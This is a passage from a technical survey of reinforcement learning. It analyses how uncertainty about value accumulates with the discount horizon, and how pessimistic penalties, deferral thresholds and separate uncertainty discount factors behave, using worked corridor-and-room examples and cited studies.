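The local term is correct. Its square root, 0.495, is the effect on value of a one-standard-deviation error in p at a single step. Because the robot uses the same estimate of p at every step, these errors add up. Weighted by the discount and the chance that the robot is still running, they total 0.495 × 50 ≈ 25. The recursion fails as it did with a single unknown reward, but here a much larger quantity is at stake at each step. Subtracting the correction of Luis and colleagues lowers the recursion's result from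 2.9 to 2.5, slightly further from 25.

A simulator can introduce the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues note that their independence assumption matches a common way of generating imagined experience, in which the agent picks a model from its ensemble at each step. In this room, that would mix models with high and low p within one rollout, and their errors would largely cancel. The agent has to keep the same model for a whole rollout to see the full spread of possible values.

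The next table shows each method applied to this room. The exponents hold when H grows and the chance of getting stuck shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

| Value difference assumed | Standard deviations added | Variances added |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | about 500 (H²) | 58 (H^1.5) |
| Spread of estimated next-state values | 25 (H^1.5) | 2.9 (H) |

The straight-line estimate is 25. A penalty for each step based on the spread of estimated next-state values is exactly the right size here, but would be ten times too large in the corridor of independent thresholds. The older version of the uncertainty Bellman equation gives 58, which is cautious in this room only because it overstates what is at stake at each step by more than enough to offset its failure to account for the repetition. Improving only its local term changes the estimate from about twice the correct size to nearly nine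 times too small.

POMBU's recursion underestimates the standard deviation by a factor that grows with the horizon. When the chance of getting stuck equals 1−γ, as it does here, the true standard deviation is about H^1.5/(4√n) and the recursion gives about H/(2√(3n)), which is too small by a factor of about 0.87√H. At γ = 0.999, with enough data for the straight-line approximation to hold, that factor would be about 27.

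### How much data a long horizon requires

An environment almost identical to the single room sets the limit on how well any algorithm can do. The theory usually assumes a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the agent asks about. The minimax sample complexity is the number of samples of each action the agent needs to estimate that action's value to within ε in the worst environment. If the standard deviation scales as H^1.5/√n, the agent needs on the order of H³/ε² samples.

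Before 2012, the best known algorithms were guaranteed to need at most on the order of H⁴ samples, while the best lower bound was of order H². Azar and colleagues showed that the number needed is of order H³. Their lower bound uses states that give a reward of 1 at each step and return to themselves with a probability p close to 1. Otherwise, they lead to a state that gives no further reward. Two such states with return probabilities p and p + α have values that differ by more than 2ε if α is of order ε/H². Telling them apart takes about p(1−p)/α² samples. With 1−p of order 1/H, this is of order (1/H) × (H⁴/ε²) = H³/ε².

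For the upper limit, they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance of the next state's value instead of its range. They then added standard deviations over the steps, which doesn't require the errors to be independent. The sum of roughly H standard deviations is at most √H times the square root of the summed variances. The variance of the return limits that summed variance, as in POMBU's bound, so the square root is of order H. The total is of order H^1.5/√n, the lower left entry in the table.

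Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settle the sample requirement up to a constant factor for algorithms that fix the number of samples in advance. They prove matching upper and lower bounds, the upper one for the simplest method, which estimates the transition probabilities and plans as if they were correct. They prove their own lower bound because they found gaps in the 2013 proof by Azar and colleagues. The H³ scaling doesn't depend on the 2013 proof, since another result gives H³, with a weaker logarithmic factor, even for algorithms that choose their samples as they go.

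These results establish how the error grows with H, but they are a poor guide to the size of a penalty. Zurek and Chen's guarantee contains a constant of 37, which they didn't try to optimize. For an environment with two states and two actions, at 95% confidence and γ = 0.99, their bound on the error falls below 100, the largest possible value, only after nearly a million samples of each action in each state. The requirement of H³/ε² samples also applies to a fixed absolute error ε. If the acceptable error grows in proportion to H, as values can, the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to H.

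A cautious agent can use Bernstein's inequality directly by subtracting a penalty at each step that depends on the variance of the next state's value. For exploration bonuses of this kind, Qian and colleagues report that using the variance instead of the range lowers the best regret guarantee by a factor of the square root of the episode length when episodes have a fixed length.

With few data, however, the inequality has another term that can dominate. In the form that Azar and colleagues use, the error at one step is at most

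√(2 Var[V(s′)] log(1/δ)/n) + 2H log(1/δ)/(3n)

where δ is now the probability that the limit fails. For the single room, with δ = 0.05, the first term is about 1.2 and the second about 2.0. Added up over the run, they come to about 160, more than the largest possible value. The second term shrinks faster as data accumulate, but it stays the larger of the two until the robot has made about 270 attempts.

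Dropping the second term for that reason would be risky. Suppose the robot had never got stuck in its 100 attempts. A model fitted to those attempts would predict no chance of getting stuck. The estimated variance of the next state's value would then be zero, and so would any penalty based on that variance alone. An ensemble whose members all predict that the robot continues would show no disagreement either. The H/n term covers cases like this, where a rare, bad outcome hasn't yet appeared in the data. A Dirichlet distribution that starts with a small imagined count for getting stuck has a similar effect.

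The H^1.5 growth occurs only in environments where a single step can lose the agent a large part of its future reward. Zurek and Chen show that the span of the optimal values, the difference between the best state's value and the worst's, can replace one of the three factors of H in the sample requirement. Suppose an attendant frees the stuck robot after 20 steps and it then carries on. Getting stuck now reduces the robot's return by at most 20, however close γ is to 1. With the same 100 attempts, the standard deviation is about 13 at γ = 0.99, where the value is 85, and about 137 at γ = 0.999, where the value is 835. The uncertainty still grows in proportion to H, because the robot reuses one estimate, but it remains about 15% of the value.

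## When propagated uncertainty outweighs the expected reward

The expected reward grows with the horizon H, so even if the penalty for uncertainty about value also grows with H, it may not exceed the reward. A long horizon therefore does not necessarily make a cautious agent refuse to act. The penalty changes the agent's choice only if it is smaller for some options than for others.

### Comparing uncertainty with reward and value

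In the corridor where every room earns 1 and the reward estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, a longer horizon should make the robot more willing to continue. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 increases the standard deviation of the value from 0.46 to 4.5, but it also increases the value from 10 to 1,000. The standard deviation therefore falls from 4.6% of the value to 0.45%. Although 4.5 is more than four times the reward for one room, a robot that stops gives up the whole value, not just one step's reward.

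Other penalties grow faster. Suppose the robot has 1,000 observations of each action in every room and β is 1. The next table shows the pessimistic value of always cleaning under four penalties. The first three, H²/√n, H^1.5/√(2n) and H/(2√n), come from the different ways of handling uncertain transitions. The fourth covers only independent reward errors, assuming each reward has a standard deviation of 1.

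| γ | H | H² penalty | H^1.5 penalty | H penalty | Independent reward errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −216 | 78 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −30,623 | 293 | 984 | 999 |

The H² penalty is larger than the value once H exceeds √n, which is about 32 here (γ ≈ 0.968). The H^1.5 penalty is larger than the value only when H exceeds 2n (γ = 0.9995). The H penalty is 1.6% of the value at every horizon.

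An agent that accumulates the H² penalty step by step subtracts H/√n from each reward. At γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, it subtracts 3.16 from a reward of 1. Comparing this kind of penalty with the reward for one step gives the same answer as comparing the totals.

No policy in the corridor can have a value of −216, because no reward is below 0. If a value must lie between 0 and H and the agent's average estimate is m, the value's standard deviation is at most √(m(H−m)). With an accurate standard deviation, the pessimistic value can therefore be negative only if m is below 0.5H when β = 1, or below 0.8H when β = 2, for every γ. A pessimistic value far below zero in the corridor is a sign that the penalty overstates the uncertainty.

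Some algorithms rule out such values. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes one that keeps pessimistic values between 0 and H. The algorithm starts from a reference policy and raises the probability of actions with higher pessimistic values. If the penalty pushes every action's value to 0, the agent follows the reference policy.

The penalty can also be too small to matter. If the local uncertainty is 0.001 at every step, a size that Luis and colleagues often found with neural networks, the standard deviation at γ = 0.99 is only about 0.22.

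### The gap between two actions

Most decisions are between actions that both continue the task. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, and it need not grow with H. Suppose the robot can clean a room with a brush or a mop. The mop earns 0.5 more reward, and both actions lead to the same next room. The gap is 0.5 at every γ, while the standard deviation of each action's value rises from 0.46 at γ = 0.9 to 4.5 at γ = 0.999.

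It doesn't follow that the robot can no longer tell which action is better. The variance of the difference between two values is:

Var[Q(a) − Q(b)] = U(a) + U(b) − 2 Cov[Q(a), Q(b)]

Errors about later rooms affect both values equally, so the covariance is γ²U(s′) and the variance of the difference is 2σ². The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.28 at every γ. An agent that compares the gap with the uncertainty of either value would become less sure of its choice as γ rises, even though the choice is no harder.

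If the two actions lead to separate corridors, the uncertainty about later rooms no longer cancels, but the gap can grow as well. Suppose every room in one corridor earns 0.1 more than every room in the other. As γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the gap grows from 1 to 10 while the standard deviation of the difference grows only from 0.65 to 2.0, so the choice becomes easier. If each corridor is instead a single room that the robot cleans repeatedly, the gap and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, and the choice is as hard as before.

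*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that asking for advice can't improve a decision when every plausible model picks the same action, even if the agent is very uncertain. The paper's example is a state with noisy rewards, but uncertainty about a future that all the actions share has the same effect. The paper proposes testing whether a possible answer would improve the decision enough to justify asking.

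### When a penalty changes the choice

If the robot must clean with either the brush, valued at 99.5, or the mop, valued at 100, the mop still has the higher value after 316 is subtracted from both. A constant penalty of c per step also preserves the ranking of whole policies when every run goes on forever, because it lowers each policy's value by cH.

The robot becomes overcautious when one of its options carries no uncertainty penalty. Stopping is worth 0 with certainty, so the robot stops if it values further cleaning at −216. Subtracting 3.16 from each reward of 1 leaves −2.16 for every further step. If the algorithm assigns no uncertainty to being stuck, the robot will therefore prefer getting permanently stuck on a threshold to continuing to clean.

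An agent can also avoid the uncertainty penalty by keeping its current policy. Zhou and colleagues' POMBU algorithm improves the policy through repeated updates. From the estimated benefit of each update, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of |r−1|√U over the steps of an imagined run, where r is an action's new probability divided by its old one. An unchanged policy has r = 1 at every step and incurs no penalty. If a longer horizon raises U but not the estimated benefit of an update, keeping the current policy eventually becomes the best choice.

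Zhou and colleagues chose this penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned model, so they intended it to limit policy changes to some extent. But the penalty also counts uncertainty that is irrelevant to the update. The changes in probability at a state sum to zero, so an error that raises the values of all actions at that state equally cancels out of the estimated improvement. The penalty still counts this error because it takes absolute values before summing.

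Penalties also change the choice when the agent has more data on some actions than on others. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this effect as the purpose of pessimism in offline learning. The horizon determines the strength of the effect. Suppose the robot can enter a corridor where it has cleaned every room 1,000 times or one where it has cleaned every room 500 times. Under the H² penalty at γ = 0.95, the penalty is 12.6 for the first corridor and 17.9 for the second. The robot enters the second if that corridor's estimated value is at least 5.3 higher.

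At γ = 0.99 the penalties are 316 and 447. They differ by 131, more than the largest possible difference in value, 100, so the robot now always enters the familiar corridor, even if it has never earned anything there. Its choice depends only on the data counts. The H^1.5 penalties differ by only 9.3, so the estimated values can still affect its choice.

### Deferral at a fixed threshold

A robot that calls the attendant whenever √U exceeds a fixed threshold doesn't compare uncertainty with reward. Suppose a building has 100 corridors. The robot has cleaned every room in the first corridor 10 times, every room in the second 20 times, and so on up to 1,000. Rooms earn an average reward of 1 per cleaning, and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. A second building has 100 single rooms with the same cleaning counts, and once the robot enters one, it would clean that room forever.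 The table shows the share of corridors or rooms in which the robot calls the attendant, with a threshold of either a fixed 0.5 or 5% of the value.

| γ | Corridors, 0.5 | Corridors, 5% of value | Single rooms, 0.5 | Single rooms, 5% of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 2% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 39% |

With the fixed threshold, the robot goes from deferring in two corridors to deferring in all of them, even though its uncertainty has shrunk relative to the value. This is the timidity predicted in the original argument, and a threshold that scales with the value avoids it.

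Designers often set fixed thresholds based on observed uncertainties. *When to ASK* (2026) uses the distribution of uncertainty during training to set the threshold for an agent that consults a language model. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026), an agent waits for a language model's plan when its uncertainty exceeds 0.1, and its average uncertainty on held-out tasks is about 0.09. These agents measure uncertainty at the current observation, so γ need not affect it directly. But if an agent applied the same threshold to √U, starting from the same average, an increase of a little over 11% would put the average above the threshold. In a corridor with independent errors, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.92 increases √U by that much.

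### A trigger based on the difference between two actions

Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Some Supervision Required*, describe a trigger that uses propagated uncertainty but has no fixed threshold on its size. Their agent learns with the help of an oracle, an existing policy that does better than random. At each step the agent compares the oracle's action, o, with its own action, a:

k = ([Q(o) + E(o)] − [Q(a) + E(a)]) / Q(a)

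E is the estimated uncertainty of a value. If k is at least a constant λ, the agent takes the oracle's action and trains to imitate it. Otherwise it takes its own action and learns from rewards as usual.

In one version of the method, E is the square root of a discounted sum:

E = √(δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Here δ is the one-step uncertainty, the square of the average difference between a value estimate and its bootstrapped target. Tai and colleagues first trained a network to predict the sum, but "value blowup" made training very unstable. Predicting its square root instead fixed the problem. If δ is the same at every step, the sum grows in proportion to H and its root in proportion to √H. In practice they estimate δ from single transitions, so the estimate also includes some of the environment's randomness.

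Subtracting one action's upper estimate from the other's removes much of the uncertainty they share, and dividing by Q(a) expresses the rest as a fraction of the value. The trigger can therefore become less sensitive as the horizon grows. Suppose two actions have equal estimated values and lead to the same next state. The one-step uncertainty is 1 for the oracle's action, and 0.04 for the agent's action and for every later step. With a reward of 1 per step, k is 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.99. With a fixed λ, this agent would consult the oracle less often at the longer horizon.

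That example holds δ constant, but a value network's errors may well grow with the values. The other version of the method sets E equal to the variance between two value networks. If all values grow tenfold, this variance grows a hundredfold, so its contribution to k grows tenfold and the agent consults the oracle more. Dividing by Q(a) also causes problems when Q(a) is near zero or negative, which can happen in the tasks that subtract 0.1 for every step before the goal.

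Tai and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 50 random seeds for each configuration. On a four-legged robot, the standard algorithm first learned to stand still. With an oracle that could mostly walk, the agent learned to walk in about 15% of the steps the standard algorithm needed. An oracle stuck in a poor strategy slowed learning slightly. The quality of the oracle mattered far more than which version of E the agent used. On five tasks with rare rewards, the method was competitive with two others that also learn from an oracle, although one did better on two tasks.

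The experiments used λ = 1 for walking tasks with γ = 0.99 and for robot-hand tasks with γ = 0.92, but λ = 0.1 for flying tasks with γ = 0.99. Evidently, λ = 1 can work at effective horizons of both 12.5 and 100. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of γ on the trigger. The results also concern learning speed, since the agent consults the oracle only during training.

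### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that uses deferral as a safety measure. They assume a fixed γ below 1 and multiply every value by 1−γ, so values lie between 0 and 1 at any horizon. The agent adds world models, from most to least probable, until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

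To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to 0 and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Both results hold for every γ below 1, so a long horizon doesn't stop the agent from eventually acting on its own.

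They give no rate, and their proof depends on discounting. If the mentor kept an advantage of a certain size forever, that advantage would have to come from ever more distant rewards, which discounting eventually makes too small to account for it. For an error tolerance of 0.01, this takes about 350 steps at γ = 0.99 and 3,500 at γ = 0.999. The proof also requires some chance that the mentor controls all of these steps, and its lower bound on that chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof therefore leaves open whether the period of frequent deferral becomes extremely long as γ approaches 1.

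*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) bounds the number of deferrals for a simpler successor. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. It defers whenever its value, again multiplied by 1−γ, is −1 or below. In expectation, the agent defers at most L × H × ln(1/w) times over its whole life, where w is the prior probability it assigns to the true environment. The bound is linear in H because of how the agent's doubts about future rewards add up. Its doubts about a reward s steps ahead sum to at most s ln(1/w) over time, and averaging over s with the discount weights gives a factor of H.

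The threshold of −1 is fixed, but the horizon affects it differently from the threshold of 0.5 in the corridors. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, except that with probability p a permanent reward of −L will begin k steps from now. Its value is:

V = 1 − (L+1)pγᵏ

With L = 100 and a disaster that would begin 100 steps ahead, the agent defers if p is at least 5.4% at γ = 0.99 or 2.2% at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.9 it never defers, because even a disaster that is sure to happen has almost no weight 100 steps away. A designer might choose a long horizon to make the agent cautious about such distant disasters. If the disaster would begin at once, the agent defers when p is at least about 2%, for every γ.

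The safety guarantee also doesn't depend on γ. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. Their proof uses an imagined disaster that begins immediately and lasts forever, and such a disaster has the same weight in the value at any horizon.

A real agent would have to compare an approximate value with the threshold. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) derives the margin by which the ideal value must differ from the threshold for the approximate and ideal values to lead to the same decision. Summing rewards over an episode of T steps, instead of averaging them, multiplies this margin by T. The margin also grows with the square root of the model's total prediction error over an episode. If every step adds the same amount to that error, the margin for summed rewards grows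 as T^1.5.

### Rescaling the penalty or the threshold

A designer who raises γ can compensate by lowering β or raising the threshold. Under the H² penalty with n = 1,000, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 when γ goes from 0.95 to 0.99 keeps the penalty at 63% of the value, so the pessimistic value is 37 instead of −216. In the building with 100 corridors, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99 keeps the deferral rate at 2%.

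The agent can also adjust the threshold. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driving agent asks for advice when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of its recent uncertainties. Multiplying all the uncertainties by ten wouldn't change when it asks. But a percentile largely fixes how often the agent asks, so it will keep asking after it has learned the task well, and it won't ask much more often if everything becomes unfamiliar.

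*ReDAct* (2026) has a small language model defer difficult decisions to a larger one. It sets the uncertainty threshold for deferral to give a target number of deferrals on a set of calibration episodes. The paper notes that the larger model's actions change the uncertainties at later steps, so a threshold chosen without deferral may miss the target. It suggests adjusting the threshold during a warm-up run with deferral switched on.

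All of these methods use a single number for every state, so they can't correct uncertainties that grow at different rates. If an agent subtracts βσ at every step, the right β for a single room is 1. For a corridor with independent errors, it would be 0.23 at γ = 0.9 and 0.071 at γ = 0.99. Using 0.071 for both the room and the corridor would make the room's penalty 14 times too small.

States near the end of an episode cause the same difficulty even when U is accurate. With three rooms left, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value only from 2.71 to 2.97 and its standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.34. If the designer divides β by ten to suit states with hundreds of steps left, the robot loses nine tenths of its caution in the last three rooms, even though the value and its uncertainty have barely changed there.

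The coefficient β can vary between states. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) multiplies a base coefficient by 2 − 1.5ρ, where ρ measures how densely the data cover the area around a state and action. But the data can be equally dense around a room that the robot will pass once and a room that it will clean forever, and both would get the same coefficient. Choosing the right coefficient for each state would require knowing which errors will recur and how many steps remain. With that information, the agent could compute U correctly and keep β constant.

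## Giving uncertainty its own discount factor

Lowering β to offset a longer horizon weakens the penalty in every state, including states with only a few steps left. A designer can instead keep β and discount uncertainty faster than reward. The uncertainty Bellman equation then contains a second discount factor, the uncertainty discount factor γ_U, in place of γ²:

U(s) = u(s) + γ_U E[U(s′)]

### How γ_U sets the size of the penalty

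If the local uncertainty is σ² at every step, the solution is U = σ²/(1−γ_U). The factor 1/(1−γ_U) plays the same role for uncertainty as H does for reward. At γ = 0.99, the derived choice, γ_U = γ² = 0.9801, makes this factor about 50, while γ_U = 0.9 makes it 10.

| γ_U | 1/(1−γ_U) | Standard deviation | Weight of variance 10 steps away | Weight of variance 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
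| 0 | 1 | σ | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.2σ | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9801 | 50 | 7.1σ | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100σ | 0.999 | 0.99 |

When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the standard deviation in the corridor rises from 7.1σ to 22.4σ under the derived recursion but stays at 3.2σ with γ_U fixed at 0.9. Lowering γ_U has little effect near the end of an episode. With three rooms left and γ = 0.99, choosing γ_U = 0.9 lowers the standard deviation by only 4%, so the robot is almost as cautious there as before.

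A free γ_U can also be larger than γ². The last row of the table gives the correct standard deviation for a robot that cleans one room forever at γ = 0.99, because the larger factor makes up for the missing covariance. But the same factor would make the uncertainty in the corridor 14 times too large, so no single γ_U suits both environments.

The local uncertainty can still depend on the horizon, as in the bound from O'Donoghue and colleagues, which contains a factor of H². With 1,000 observations of each action and γ_U = 0.9, the standard deviation is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999, compared with 22 and 707 under the derived recursion. A separate discount factor therefore removes the growth from adding up more steps, but the penalty still grows in proportion to H.

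Algorithms that subtract a penalty from each reward can also use a separate discount factor, γ_U, for the penalties if they sum them separately from the rewards. The penalties then total βσ/(1−γ_U). At γ = 0.99, this total is correct for independent errors if γ_U is about 0.86. For the single room, it is correct if γ_U = γ.

### The loss of the variance interpretation

The recursion of Luis and colleagues gives the exact variance of the value when it uses the factor γ², but with any other factor U is not the variance of the value that the agent is maximizing.

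If only the rewards are uncertain and their errors are independent, U is instead the variance of a value discounted by √γ_U. For γ_U = 0.9, that discount factor is 0.949, which gives an effective horizon of about 19 steps. The agent therefore estimates reward over a horizon of 100 steps but subtracts its uncertainty about reward over a horizon of only about 19.

The coefficient β then no longer corresponds to a fixed confidence level. With normally distributed errors and the correct U, β = 1.64 gives the true value a 95% chance of exceeding the pessimistic value. In the corridor with γ_U = 0.9, the same β gives a 77% chance at γ = 0.99 and 59% at γ = 0.999. Multiplying β by 2.2 would restore the 95% level at γ = 0.99 for states far from the end, but it would make the penalty with three rooms left more than twice the right size.

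The agent still ranks options by their nearby uncertainty. Suppose one corridor has a local variance of 0.04 in each of its first 10 rooms and none afterwards. In a second corridor, the robot knows the first 20 rooms exactly, and every later room has a local variance of 0.04. At γ = 0.99, the derived standard deviations are 0.60 for the first corridor and 1.16 for the second. With γ_U = 0.9, they are 0.51 and 0.22, so the ranking reverses.

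A designer may want this reversal, since the robot can still call the attendant when it reaches the unfamiliar rooms. But the robot may then set out for a room and stop when it gets there. Suppose a storeroom 20 rooms away has a value of 10 with a standard deviation of 6, the rooms on the way offer no reward or uncertainty, and β = 2. At the storeroom, the pessimistic value is 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot would stop. From 20 rooms away with γ_U = 0.9, the value is 8.2 and the penalty is 4.2, so the robot sets out. With γ_U = γ², the value and the penalty shrink in the same proportion, so the pessimistic value is negative at every distance and the robot never sets out.

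Economists call a change of this kind a preference reversal. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, study reversals in agents whose attitudes to delay and to risk can be set separately. The risk they study is the spread of returns in a known environment, so their results don't directly concern epistemic uncertainty, but they show that a single discount factor is too restrictive for some preferences.

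In their example, an agent crosses a grid to one of six targets, which lie 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 moves away. The second target gives a reward of 70 or 0 with equal probability, the fourth always gives 20, and the sixth gives 40 or 30. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.8, the agent chooses the second target if it is indifferent to risk, the third if it is moderately averse and the fourth if it is strongly averse. With hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+t), the risk-neutral agent chooses a nearer target, the first, and the moderately and strongly averse agents choose farther ones, the fifth and sixth respectively.

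Moghimi and colleagues score risky returns with the entropic risk measure, which for small spreads subtracts an amount proportional to the variance. A delay of t steps multiplies the value by γᵗ and the variance by γ²ᵗ, so the penalty shrinks relative to the value by a factor of γᵗ, to 37% after 100 steps at γ = 0.99. They prove that for smooth measures like this one, the agent's choices become risk-neutral in the distant future, so it could ignore risk after a long enough horizon with little loss. For epistemic uncertainty, this suggests an alternative to γ_U, which is to subtract a multiple of U instead of √U. This gives distant uncertainty less weight while keeping U a variance.

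That agent can also reverse its preferences if it re-evaluates its options at each step. Moghimi and colleagues avoid reversals by having the agent use the time and the rewards collected so far to keep judging outcomes as it did at the start. With hyperbolic discounting and no risk aversion, this agent outscored one that reset its objective at each step in 39 of 50 Atari games. The median improvement was 18% over three seeds. But a cautious robot using this method would enter the storeroom because the plan looked acceptable 20 rooms earlier, and it isn't obvious that a designer should prefer this to a wasted journey.

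### The argument for keeping γ²

Xu and colleagues derive γ² by assuming independent errors. They also consider using γ³ to make their agent more robust to random noise, but reject it because cubed weights belong to the third central moment, which measures skewness.

They also give a practical reason for γ². A shorter horizon for uncertainty keeps their agent from favoring imagined states that seem interesting only because the model's errors compound. But this reason doesn't require γ² specifically. Suppose the local variance grows by 3% with each imagined step. At γ = 0.99, the sum weighted by γ² grows without limit, because 1.03 × 0.9801 is greater than 1. With γ_U = 0.9, it converges to about 14 times the first step's variance. If distant estimates are this unreliable, there is a practical reason to use a smaller factor than the mathematical argument allows.

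The local term in their implementation also differs from the variance it is meant to represent. It is a divergence between the model's beliefs about a hidden state before and after an observation. Xu and colleagues show that this divergence is proportional to a variance only if the two beliefs have about the same spread. The divergence isn't in units of squared reward, and a separate coefficient sets its weight against reward. The agent still learned 1.67 times as fast as its baseline, averaged over 20 simulated control tasks.

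### Exploration values in a world without reward

A method with an explicit discount factor for uncertainty comes from Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein (2018), in *DORA the Explorer*. Their agent learns ordinary action values and, alongside them, "E-values" for an imaginary copy of the environment in which every reward is 0. The true E-values are therefore all 0, but the agent starts them at 1. After each step it updates the E-value of the action it took:

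E(s, a) ← (1−α)E(s, a) + αγ_E E(s′, a′)

Here α is the learning rate, a′ is the agent's next action, and γ_E is the exploration discount factor. An E-value that is still high means the agent hasn't yet learned how little the action and its consequences are worth in the copy.

If γ_E = 0, the E-value after n visits is (1−α)ⁿ, so its logarithm to the base 1−α is n. With a higher γ_E, the E-value also depends on what the agent has tried later along the trajectory. Choshen and colleagues call this logarithm a generalized counter. In a test where one action leads to a choice among k endings, the agent had to try all k endings to add about 1 to the first action's counter.

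E-values stay between 0 and 1 for every γ_E below 1 because each update averages the old E-value with γ_E times another E-value, and neither number exceeds 1. By contrast, U adds new local uncertainty at every step and can reach u/(1−γ_U). Choshen and colleagues also prove that the largest E-value along a loop falls when the agent completes the loop. The update uses the E-value of the next action the agent takes, because using the highest E-value could let an action the agent never tries keep the other E-values high.

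The horizon still affects how long E-values take to fall. If an action always returns the robot to the same room and the robot always repeats it, each visit multiplies E by 1 − α(1−γ_E). With α = 0.1, the generalized counter takes about 10 visits to rise by 1 at γ_E = 0.9, and about 105 at γ_E = 0.99. A cautious agent with a fixed threshold on E would therefore defer for about ten times as many visits at the longer horizon.

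Choshen and colleagues tested E-values on a "bridge", a small environment where the best policy is to keep moving east. On a bridge of length 5, they added the inverse of the generalized counter to each reward as a bonus and varied γ_E from 0 to 0.9. The agent's action values approached the correct ones faster when γ_E was higher. On a bridge of length 15, with γ_E = 0.9, agents using E-values were the first to reach low errors. Agents that explored at random with a fixed probability failed to converge, as did a standard method based on visit counts.

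They also compared the counters with the actual errors in the action values. On the short bridge, actions with the same generalized count had nearly the same relative error, while actions with the same number of visits could have very different ones. This is evidence that E-values track how much the agent has left to learn, which a good final score alone wouldn't show.

The match arises because, when rewards and transitions are deterministic and the policy is fixed, the error in an action value follows the same update as E, with γ in place of γ_E. E-values then measure how much of the initial guess remains in the estimate. They don't measure the statistical error from a small sample of noisy rewards, which falls as 1/√n rather than exponentially. This also suggests γ_E = γ as the natural choice, since the update propagates an error rather than a variance.

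Choshen and colleagues compared γ_E = 0 with γ_E = 0.99 in MountainCar, a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Averaged over 50 simulations, the agent with γ_E = 0.99 reached the goal more reliably. Like the short-bridge experiment, this shows that propagating uncertainty works better than counting visits one step at a time. Neither experiment shows an advantage in discounting uncertainty faster than reward.

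### Separate horizons for reward and novelty

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tested different discount factors for reward and for an exploration bonus. Their agent trains one network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error tends to be high for observations unlike those seen before, so the agent receives the error as a reward for novelty. Its value network has two outputs, or heads, one for the game's rewards and one for novelty. The agent adds the two values, but each head can have its own discount factor.

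The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. A reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999. With the novelty discount at 0.99, raising the reward discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Raising the novelty discount to 0.999 as well lowered the score. The best setting therefore had a horizon of 1,000 steps for reward and 100 for novelty.

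The second head doesn't explain the improvement. When both reward streams ended with the game and had the same discount factor, the agent with two heads did slightly worse than the agent with one.

With novelty as the only reward, the agent instead found more rooms with a novelty discount of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues note that this conflicts with the earlier result, but they describe the effect of the discount in the novelty-only runs as not significant.

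They caution that their comparison of discount factors averaged five random seeds, and that performance was very different when they ran ten other seeds of the best setting. They suspect that early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, produce many outliers. The comparison also used an earlier version of their code, and they recommend comparing new work with the later runs. The finding that a longer novelty horizon hurts performance is based on a few runs of one game with unusually erratic results.

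Even if the finding is right, it is probably weak evidence about a bonus or penalty that grows too large. Burda and colleagues divide novelty by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its discounted returns. If novelty varied independently from step to step, raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 would roughly triple this standard deviation, and the division would cancel the increase. Normalization thus removes much of the horizon's effect on the bonus's size, but the horizon still changes which future states count and how hard the value is to learn. The penalty βσH has no such correction unless a designer adds one.

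A short novelty horizon may have its own drawback. To finish the first level, the agent must save two keys for the last doors instead of opening nearer ones for an immediate reward. With the usual novelty discount of 0.99, it rarely saved them. Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent gets too little novelty reward for saving the keys, but they didn't test whether a longer horizon would help.

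A separate value head for novelty can share reward's discount. The agent in Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), *When Should Agents Explore?*, uses the same novelty signal with a separate head, and discounts both reward and novelty by 0.997. It explores in bursts within an episode, and across seven Atari games it improved on agents that explored at random steps or for whole episodes. Pîslar and colleagues also tried a mode that pursues game reward with a shorter horizon, such as γ = 0.97, but the results were inconclusive.

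### One discount factor for each policy

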